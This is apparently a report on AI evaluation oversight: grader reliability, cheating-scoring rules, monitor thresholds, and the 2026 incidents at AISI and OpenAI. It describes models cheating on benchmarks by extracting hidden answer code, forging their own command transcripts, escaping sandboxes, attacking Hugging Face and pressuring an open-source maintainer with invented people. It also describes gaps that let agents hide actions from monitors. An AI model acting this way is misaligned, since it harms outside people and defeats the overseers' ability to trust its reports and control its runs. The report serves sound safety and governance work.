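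*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. Using 6,442 examples that people had checked, it found that automated judges grading attacks on models did only slightly better than a coin toss on average, and greatly overestimated how many attacks had succeeded. These findings are compatible with the more favorable ones, because developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of examples and then use it on text that an attacker has distorted. Selection probably makes the overestimate worse, because an attacker who tries hundreds of prompts and keeps whatever the judge marks as a success also keeps the judge's mistakes.

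How well models grade also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found model judges generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising violence. Bad financial advice can be politely worded, so a model may have the same trouble grading it as a rater without training in finance. Using small models as graders is another risk. For *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three fairly small models graded about 280,000 responses and were unanimous on only about 22% of them. The paper's main results use the majority vote, which gives each response a single label even when the graders disagree.

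Graders can also be too strict. *Grading the Grader* (2026) compared automated graders with people who had read 153 full transcripts of data-analysis tasks. The graders never passed a wrong answer, but at first they missed many right ones because the agent had buried them in long-winded output. A grader this strict would be safe for certifying that a model can do something useful, but unsafe in a test for dangerous abilities, because it would make the model look less capable than it is.

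All of this depends on the grader marking honestly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated cases in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. The study itself used Petri, with 20 runs per model and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The researchers read transcripts by hand to choose their main cases, and warn that the error bars on their charts cover only the uncertainty from the small number of runs, not mistakes by the judge.

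### What counts as a pass

Even a perfect grader depends on somebody's definition of success. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

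| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

There is a case for each rule. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill. Discarding the attempt, which seems neutral, left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not fully automate AI research.

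METR published all three numbers. If an executive had received only one of them, whoever chose the scoring rule would have largely made the executive's decision. A named person should therefore choose the rule before the runs begin, and the report should include the results under other rules when they differ this much.

A team can also leave out the rule. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They had already found a way to compute the flags without using the intended weakness, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had apparently never implemented that check, so the computed flags would have passed.

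A team that uses a published benchmark such as ExploitGym may not have written any of its tasks. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken into by the intended route, a flaw its makers did not plan. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* reports OpenAI's finding that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group. OpenAI also estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, are broken. A broken task makes a low score hard to interpret and gives the model a reason to look for a way round. The makers of a benchmark can vouch for its design but not for every developer's use of it. A named person on the team that adopts it has to answer for that use, and should check that the tasks work before anyone relies on the score. Anthropic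 now asks outside testers of its unfiltered models to confirm that every hacking challenge can in principle be solved.

### What the threshold decides

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found six serious ones. Suppose an automated monitor had screened them all, catching 95% of the serious runs and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Both rates are illustrative. On average, the monitor would catch 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 serious runs and raise 0.01 × 141,000 = 1,410 false alarms, or about 1,416 flags in all. About 0.4% of the flags would be serious runs. A person would need 118 hours to read them all at five minutes each, which is little time for a run that may have lasted more than a day.

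The monitor scores each run, and somebody has to choose the lowest score that counts as a flag. That threshold and the other two settings in this table are assumed.

| Setting | Serious runs caught, out of 6 | Flags | Share that are real | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 4.8 | 146 | 3.3% | 12 hours |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 5.7 | 1,416 | 0.4% | 118 hours |
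| Loose: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 5.9 | 7,056 | 0.08% | 588 hours |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one saves more than 100 hours and loses, on average, about one serious run. A manager with a deadline can see the saving at once, but nobody sees the run that the monitor missed. The average also understates the possible loss. Four of the six runs involved the same model attacking the same company, so a monitor that missed one of them might well have missed all four.

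The time available for reading also limits how many serious runs a team can find. A team that keeps the middle setting but has only 40 hours can read 480 flags. If it picks the flags at random, it should expect to find about two of the six serious runs.

The threshold should therefore be decided by someone who would have to answer for a missed run, not by whoever pays for the reading or wants the model released. At a developer, this could be the safety lead who approved switching off the filters. A contractor can propose a setting based on trial runs, but before the test begins, the developer should approve in writing both the setting and enough hours for the reading it requires.

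*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) considers two ways a team can combine scanners. Flagging a transcript if either scanner does catches more problems, while giving weight to agreement between scanners reduces false alarms. Most of the scanners it tested broadly followed human judgement, but one, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for failures in the test's tools, could barely distinguish good transcripts from bad. Under the first method, a scanner like that would add transcripts to review but catch very few extra problems, so each scanner needs to be checked on its own first.

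Another remedy is to have a second model review the first one's flags. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a model to find episodes in which coding agents had failed their users, and it returned 29,896. The model tended to flag conduct that the user had not complained about and to attribute problems to the agent without evidence in the log. A second model kept only 53.9% of the episodes. A similar reduction would nearly halve the number of episodes a person has to read, but the second model might also reject a real incident, so a person should check a sample of what it rejects.

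Human reviewers also misjudge automated flags. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that some of its reviewers had dismissed real problems as false positives. The flags concerned training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns by trial and error, not transcripts of safety tests. The mistakes kept flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. By the spring, problems were appearing faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them.

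This can happen because a reviewer who dismisses every flag is right 99.6% of the time when only 0.4% of flags are real. Anthropic's reviewers probably saw a higher share of real flags, since during a month-long freeze that began in April the company flagged over 10% of its environments and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers could also write down a reason for each dismissal, and a second person could reread a sample.

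### Investigators who relied on AI analysts

Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI to examine roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At a million tokens per transcript, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read the transcripts alone.

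The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. OpenAI provided the computing credits for this, worth about $400,000, for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and the investigators had to take much of it on trust. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

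Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators expect that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the attackers seem more innocent or more impressive than they were. It was also analyzing copies of itself, which made up about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

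The transcripts were not wholly reliable either. In at least 96 of them, agents had tampered with the record of their own commands, so the transcript did not match what the machine did. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but the agents were learning how to forge a transcript, and every stage of an automated pipeline after the run relies on the transcript being accurate.

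It is hard to say how much the AI analysts contributed to what the investigation missed at first. According to MINT Research, the forged commands and the role of the agents' main organiser became clear only on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied about 1,200 more transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but they say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. Their report is easier to trust because they admit all this, name the model and say that they are less confident in their findings than they would be about a simpler incident.

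### Whether responsibility survives delegation to software

Even if the people who use a program remain responsible for its grades, someone has to be able to show months later what those people did. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) looks for such evidence in software development, where AI agents now write code and sometimes approve it. It compares the documentation for four coding tools with eighteen terms of service and similar policies from seven providers.

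The terms of Cursor, one of the tools, make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion it makes. According to its documentation, however, Cursor can evaluate suggestions itself and record an approval if the risk falls below a level that a person has set in advance. The user is therefore answerable for a judgement they may never have made, which Farrag and Saber compare to Elish's moral crumple zone.

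They also found nothing in the documentation that would record whether the user had carried out the duty. The audit log on GitHub, where many teams store their code, shows that somebody submitted a review but not whether the reviewer approved the change. Even a recorded approval shows only that somebody with authority clicked a button, not what that person understood.

Farrag and Saber studied documents, not what programmers actually do, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Other readers checked eight of its claims that something was missing from the documentation and refuted five, and Farrag and Saber revised the paper accordingly. The conflict between Cursor's terms and its product seems the more secure finding because it does not depend on a document being missing.

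A test pipeline could easily have the same gap. A contract might make the developer's safety lead answerable for 141,006 runs, and the software might report that it had reviewed every flag, without any record that a person had read one. Farrag and Saber distinguish between whether a system compels a check and whether a person performs it. A pipeline in which one model must approve another's grades compels a check that no person performs, yet it can look like human oversight on a diagram.

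A serious objection to holding anyone responsible for such a pipeline's output is that no safety lead can read 141,006 transcripts, so it seems unfair to blame one for a mistake deep in a long machine-written report. Farrag and Saber cite work by Romanchuk and Bondar on this kind of "responsibility vacuum", where nobody has both the authority to make a decision and the capacity to assess it.

Whoever starts an automated pipeline takes a known risk, like the driver with epilepsy. That person may not be to blame for a particular wrong grade but can answer for using an unvalidated grader or a threshold set to suit the deadline, or for allowing 40 hours for reading that needed 118. Under Thompson's test, this holds only if the person could have changed those things. If an executive imposed them, the executive should answer for them instead.

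### Norms for automated results

Each choice in the pipeline needs a named person responsible for it and a record of what that person did. The contractor can be responsible for the technical choices, while the developer remains responsible for those that determine how much risk it accepts.

| Choice | Owner | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and borrowed tasks | Developer's safety lead | Who wrote each task and who confirmed that it works |
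| Grader and its instructions | Contractor's test lead | Agreement with human labels, model version |
| Scoring rule for cheating | Developer's safety lead | The rule, its date and the result under other rules |
| Threshold and reading time | Developer's safety lead | Flags raised, read and dismissed |
| Conclusion | Executive who decides on release | Which parts rest on transcripts that a person read |

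Validating the grader means comparing its labels with those of people who cannot see them, on transcripts from the same kind of test. The results should list misses and false alarms separately, because either can go unnoticed in a single agreement figure. The contractor should repeat the comparison whenever the grading model changes. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a statistical method for calculating how many human labels a team needs for a given precision when a model supplies the rest. It allows that model ratings might replace human ones when the stakes are low, but treats expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment.

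Human labels can be wrong too. In *Chain of Risk*, the human annotators' scores correlated with each other at only 0.74 to 0.78, slightly below the correlation between the models' scores and the humans'. This is a good reason to have a third person settle disagreements and to tell the decision-maker when experts could not agree. But without human labels, nobody would know whether the grader was as good as a person or no better than chance.

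People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag, of which the example has 139,590. If a reader checks 300 and finds nothing wrong, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 300, or 1%, of the unflagged runs are bad. That still allows for about 1,400 bad runs. If the monitor missed only one serious run, a sample of this size would almost certainly miss it too. Random sampling is much better at revealing a common kind of misconduct that nobody set the monitor to detect. To test for rare failures, the team can plant transcripts of known incidents among the others and count how many reach a human reader. This tests both the software and the people who dismiss flags.

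Finally, anyone who publishes a result should state which stages a model carried out, which model it was, how closely its judgments matched people's and how many transcripts a person read. Publishing details of how a grader works could help models to cheat it, since OpenAI's agents read the ExploitGym paper for clues about how the scorer worked. But a developer can keep the grader's instructions private and still publish its error rates.

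## Supervising a test while it runs

Reading transcripts afterwards cannot undo what a model did to somebody's computers, so a hacking test also needs supervisors who can find a fault before the run starts or interrupt the run once something goes wrong. In 2026 this supervision failed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and at OpenAI. Both were running tests on their own machines, without contractors.

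### Six tasks, two organisations

Before a run, somebody has to approve the set-up, including the network access and which filters are switched off, and somebody has to check that the machines match the approved plan. During the run, a supervisor watches what the model does and stops it if it goes outside the scope of the test. Anyone who sees a warning sign has to report it to someone who can act on it. As models improve, somebody also has to review whether old decisions are still safe, which is easy to forget because it isn't part of any single run.

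When the developer and the operator (the organisation that hosts the machines and starts the runs) are different, each can do only part of most tasks.

| Task | What the operator can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the set-up | Propose the network access and explain why the test needs it | Agree to switch off the filters, or refuse |
| Verify it | Try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox | Ask for the result before giving access to the model |
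| Watch the run | See commands, network traffic and the model's output | See what passes through its own servers, if the agreement allows |
| Stop it | Shut down the machines | Withdraw access to the model |
| Pass on warnings | Tell the developer and anyone affected | Tell other organisations that test the same model |
| Review old judgements | Notice that its tests have become riskier | Warn that a new model is much more capable |

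Either the developer or the operator can stop a run, but with different effects. If the developer withdraws access, the model can no longer give commands, but programs it has already started may keep running on the operator's machines. Only the operator can see all the network traffic, so it is usually better placed to monitor the run.

### An internet connection left open on purpose

In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one challenge, split among seven models. The institute had switched off the developers' hacking filters and given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

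Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

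On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the model's activity within minutes, and within about an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The team responded quickly to the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier, on July 25. The monitoring was meant for general security and wasn't built to follow the test, so a model that used less conspicuous traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

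The network was set up as AISI intended, so checking it against the plan would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the approval, because AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. All its other evaluations already had finer network controls, so this one looks more like an overlooked exception than a sign of general disregard for the danger.

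The instructions had gaps too. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed that explanation. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the model to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the scope. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because models also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions.

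The runs were not fully separate. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and left accounts and files that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public. A supervisor who looks at one run at a time can miss these connections. Ending a run safely includes removing whatever it has left on the internet.

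Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. If that is right, Anthropic had a better monitor for this model than the organisation running the test. But Anthropic has not publicly shown that its systems would have caught the behaviour, and it had failed to notice the break-ins in Irregular's environment until it went looking for them.

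Warnings also passed slowly between the organisations. AISI contacted OpenAI on August 3, six days after the alert. An institute needs time to establish what happened, but a developer can do more with an incomplete warning on the first day than with a complete one later. For example, it can ask other testers of the same model to check their networks.

### Where OpenAI's warning stopped

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of behaviour that people at OpenAI had seen weeks earlier. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work on separate tasks without internet access, but they shared a service for installing software. They began leaving each other notes on that service and found ways to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

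| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No halt; the report does not say whom the team told |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service | They took it offline, and colleagues rebuilt it |
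| July 7 | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not grasped that agents were working together | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 17 | OpenAI had read that Hugging Face had been attacked | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led responders to the agents' activity, then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

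The warning failed at a different point each time. In late May, it seems not to have reached anyone who treated it as urgent. On June 27, it reached people who could recommend a halt, but they misjudged it. The July 5 incident was serious enough to involve leaders, but they did not know what the earlier observers had seen. They treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software and fixed that flaw. If they had known that the agents were sharing discoveries, they would have had good reason to expect the agents to find another way out. The agents were back on the internet by July 8, a day after the restart, and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

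Restarting the tests was probably the most damaging of these decisions. In late May and June, people were interpreting odd behaviour in a system that still worked. By July 7, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of part of its infrastructure, and the tests had already stopped. Waiting another week to restart them would have delayed some results.

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26 that assess the early signs differently. The technical report concludes that with hindsight some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses "should have" instead, which comes closer to admitting a fault. Neither account explains why the June responders thought it was safe to continue, so outsiders cannot tell whether the responders lacked information, authority or a rule to follow.

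OpenAI had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if the recipient acts on it, and the people who received the June alert let the test continue.

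Under the new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. In June, the test continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. OpenAI aims to send such alerts within 30 minutes of the behaviour coming to light, so a dangerous run could still last about an hour. Stopping the run within an hour would have been soon enough in July, when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers more than eleven hours after they first extracted secrets from them. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

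OpenAI has promised to make clear who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart, but it has not published which roles will have these powers. It did restart more carefully after the July attack. It says it paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

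OpenAI's new procedures apply to tests on its own machines. A developer that delegates a test has to get another organisation to supervise it. Anthropic published rules for this in its August 31 post, and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them. The rules apply in full when a partner runs hacking tests with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally.

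By default, the test runs in a sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The rules call for checking this setup before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

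Before the runs begin, the tester has the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. Humans supervise the attempt closely, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Both steps take place offline, preferably inside a second sandbox. The tester also confirms that the challenge can be solved.

Every prompt must set out the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, with the limits phrased as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" is false, as it was in Irregular's environment.

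During the run, a monitor given the scope tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise. Such monitoring would probably have ended AISI's incident when the model first dealt with the outside project, days before the Tor alert.

The live monitor matters more than the wording of the prompt. In later experiments, AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, and The Indian Express reports that the model attacked just as often. Such reminders had sometimes worked in Anthropic's own replays of other incidents, so a developer should include them but not rely on them.

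The published rules make the tester responsible for the rehearsal, the solvability check and the live monitoring, but do not specify who must verify the network. Presumably it is the tester, who makes the commitment. The rules also leave open whether the monitor alerts someone at the tester or at Anthropic, and what Anthropic will do if a tester ignores the rules.

### What the institute and OpenAI changed

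AISI set out its own changes when it disclosed its incident. On August 4, OpenAI published a list of matters to review in outside testing. Anthropic's document contains rules for partners, AISI's contains plans for its own tests, and OpenAI's only lists questions.

| Matter | Anthropic's rules | AISI's changes | OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default, with exceptions | Staff must justify it each time; finer network controls | How to assess requests for it |
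| Isolation | Verification before every evaluation | Sandbox suited to each test | What to expect of testers |
| Solvable tasks | Tester confirms | Extra checks | Not listed |
| Scope | Instructions in every prompt | Limits in advance on what a misbehaving model can do | How to agree on it |
| Live monitoring | Alerts a human and ends the run | Flags or blocks forbidden actions | What to expect of testers |
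| Notice of incidents | Not covered | No new rule announced | Clearer process |

The institute takes the most cautious approach to scope, because it assumes that a model may ignore its instructions. In October, AISI (2026) reported extensive work on security, sandboxing and monitoring, and insisted that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour. The institute had admitted failing to revisit an old risk judgement, and none of these measures guarantees that anyone will do so in future. Requiring staff to justify internet access each time should help, provided they consider the model they are about to test instead of copying earlier reasons.

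Only OpenAI's list includes telling other organisations about an incident. It also covers passwords and stop conditions. The company said it would carry out the review "in the coming weeks" and bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers. It does not appear to have published the results by mid-November.

OpenAI did publish other plans for working with outsiders. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that the company announced in September, including time to fix a fault before an assessor publishes it. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas as OpenAI's safety arguments, its most important safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misalignment. The principles cover matters such as access, methods, independence and publication.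 These plans could improve the scrutiny of OpenAI, but they do not settle who checks a contractor's network or who can stop its run.

### When two supervisors are worse than one

It seems safer for both the developer and the contractor to check a network. If each check misses 10% of faults and the two are independent, 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. OpenAI similarly recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

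In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan, writing about guards at nuclear facilities, argued that extra protection can backfire in three ways. The additions can fail together or introduce new dangers. For example, each extra guard is one more person who might steal. People, unlike firewalls, may also shirk because they expect others to do the checking. And an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks.

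Suppose that the developer and the contractor each skip the check half the time because each expects the other to do it. A party that skips the check misses every fault, and one that does it misses 10%, so each party misses 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55% of faults on average. If their misses are independent, 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of faults get past both of them. A single supervisor who always checked would miss only 10%.

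If each party skips a fraction *s* of its checks, the combined miss rate is (0.1 + 0.9*s*)². This rises above 10% once *s* passes about 24%, so adding a second supervisor can do more harm than good even if both parties do most of their checks. The miss rate is higher if they skip at the same times, perhaps because both are busy in the week before a release. If both skip the same half of their checks, the miss rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 50%.

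These percentages are illustrative, and no published evidence shows that Anthropic and Irregular skipped a check because each was relying on the other. AISI's incident fits Sagan's third danger better. The institute left out explicit limits on internet use because it thought alignment training might make them unnecessary.

Supervisors can also fail together when they rely on the same information. If the contractor and the developer both read "offline" in the same settings file, the second check adds almost nothing. Using two copies of one automated monitor has the same weakness. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but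 the reviewers had not verified this.

Two monitors of different kinds are more useful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated, and they warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might be misled by it, but a rule that blocks every address outside the agreed network would apply regardless.

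The developer and the contractor should have different jobs. The contractor could check the network for open routes, and the developer could withhold access to the model until it received the dated results. Skipping the check would then delay the test, and the developer would have evidence to examine rather than only a promise. Occasionally, before any model is connected, the developer could have someone deliberately open a route to see whether the contractor notices. One named person at the contractor would still answer for the check.

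Anyone watching a run, at either organisation, should be able to pause it without permission, because an unnecessary pause usually delays the test by only a few hours, while failing to pause may harm someone who has nothing to do with it. Only one named person should be able to restart the run, after hearing from everyone who reported a problem. Under this rule, before the tests at OpenAI resumed on July 7, somebody would have had to ask the June responders what they had seen.

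### Realistic tests and independent testers

Controls like these can make a test less informative. AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it. OpenAI similarly says that a standard harness can understate a model's abilities if the harness lacks features that would help with the task. If a developer trusts a score that is too low, it may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards and harm far more people than a faulty test would.

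Testers can keep some of this realism without giving models access to the whole internet. AISI wanted its models to be able to download tools, and a local store of approved software can provide those. But OpenAI's agents had such a store and got out through it. Limited access is safer than open access, but the run still needs a live monitor and somebody ready to stop it.

Stopping a run early also prevents researchers from seeing what the model would have done next. They can recover some of that evidence by recreating the situation afterwards. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's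 reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Some information will still be lost, but the people targeted by a live attack never agreed to take part in the test.

Testers can't tell a model its limits if they want to learn whether it respects limits nobody has stated. They should leave those instructions out only when the model cannot reach anything real.

The rules give developers some control over the people who examine them. Under Anthropic's rules, a tester needs the developer's cooperation to get internet access for an unreleased model. A developer could refuse the conditions in which its model looks worst and present the refusal as caution. If the live monitor's alerts went to the developer, they might also reveal what an outside assessor was testing before the assessor had finished.

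Developers already use the terms of access to limit what outsiders learn. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these arrangements. These terms concern confidential information rather than network safety, but they show that a condition that protects a company's secrets can also shape an inquiry.

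The danger of a real break-in justifies letting the developer set minimum containment standards for a model with its filters off, but not letting it choose the questions, the scoring or the timing of publication. The standards should be public and the same for every tester, including the developer's own staff. A developer that refuses internet access should give its reason in writing, and the tester should be free to publish it.

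When a contractor runs the test, alerts can go to both the contractor and the developer, since the developer commissioned the test and will see the results anyway. When a government institute runs the test, its own duty officer should receive the alerts and have the power to stop the run. The developer would learn promptly that its model had left the scope and what it had reached, but would not see the rest of the test. The developer could still withdraw access to the model in an emergency, and the institute could disclose the withdrawal.

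## Outside assessors, their independence and who checks them

A developer that sets the containment rules has some influence over the people who examine its model. It has much more if it also pays them, approves their staff, decides what they see and edits what they publish. Evaluation contractors accept most of these conditions because they work for a customer, but an outside assessor is supposed to reach its own conclusion. Under the same conditions, readers may be unsure whether that conclusion is the assessor's or the developer's.

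### One firm in two roles

A contractor returns a score for the developer to interpret, whereas an assessor interprets the results itself and puts its name to the judgement. Some firms do both kinds of work. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, OpenAI said it had worked with "independent third party labs such as METR, Apollo Research, and Pattern Labs". Pattern Labs is now called Irregular. OpenAI had presented Irregular as an independent check on its models a year before one of those models broke into a real website from Irregular's test environment.

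A firm can hold both roles honestly if they concern different things. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune opinion article by the head of a company that sells AI assessments, gives an example of a conflict in which a firm helps to design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Irregular would face the same conflict if a customer asked for its opinion on whether the customer's outside testing was safe.

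An assessor answers for its method and its conclusion. It has to show that its test could have found the problem and that the evidence supports its conclusion, and it has to state what it did not examine. It does not answer for the decision to release the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them, so the company still has to decide how to act on them. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026, it was answerable for its choice of scoring rules and for its warning that none of the three figures was robust, while OpenAI was answerable for releasing a model whose ability nobody had measured well.

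### Money, staff, access and time

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors that includes METR, wrote the voluntary standard AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. The assessor needs enough access to the model (at least the freedom to ask it anything, and ideally a view of its internal workings), enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. It also needs control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

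Adan and colleagues think these conditions are not enough if somebody else can withdraw the equipment. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. Groups that designed tests without controlling the computers, money or model access they needed never achieved more than partial independence. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no record shows that it ran any models. An assessor at a developer's offices also works on somebody else's machines, though it is far better funded than most of these groups.

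Assessors have done more to secure their financial independence than any other kind. METR is funded by donations, takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. Newmoney, a Greek news site, reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in all of 2024. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, also refuses money from the leading developers and their executives.

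Both organisations still accept free use of the developers' models, which would otherwise be a large expense. Adan and colleagues count this free use as only partly under the assessor's control because the provider can cancel it. Donations do not buy access either. The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited connections that assessors complain about to this dependence. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that several testers often share one connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit.

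Brundage has suggested two ways to pay for assessments on a larger scale: a common fund that the whole industry pays into, or a rule that the company pays but somebody else picks the assessor. The second would be easier to start because it needs no new fund, only a body that both sides trust to choose. The developer could still object to individual researchers. Developers have a fair reason to want this power because an assessor's employee could take trade secrets to a rival. A developer could protect itself by checking researchers for security risks and conflicts of interest, but not for their opinions, and by putting each refusal in writing.

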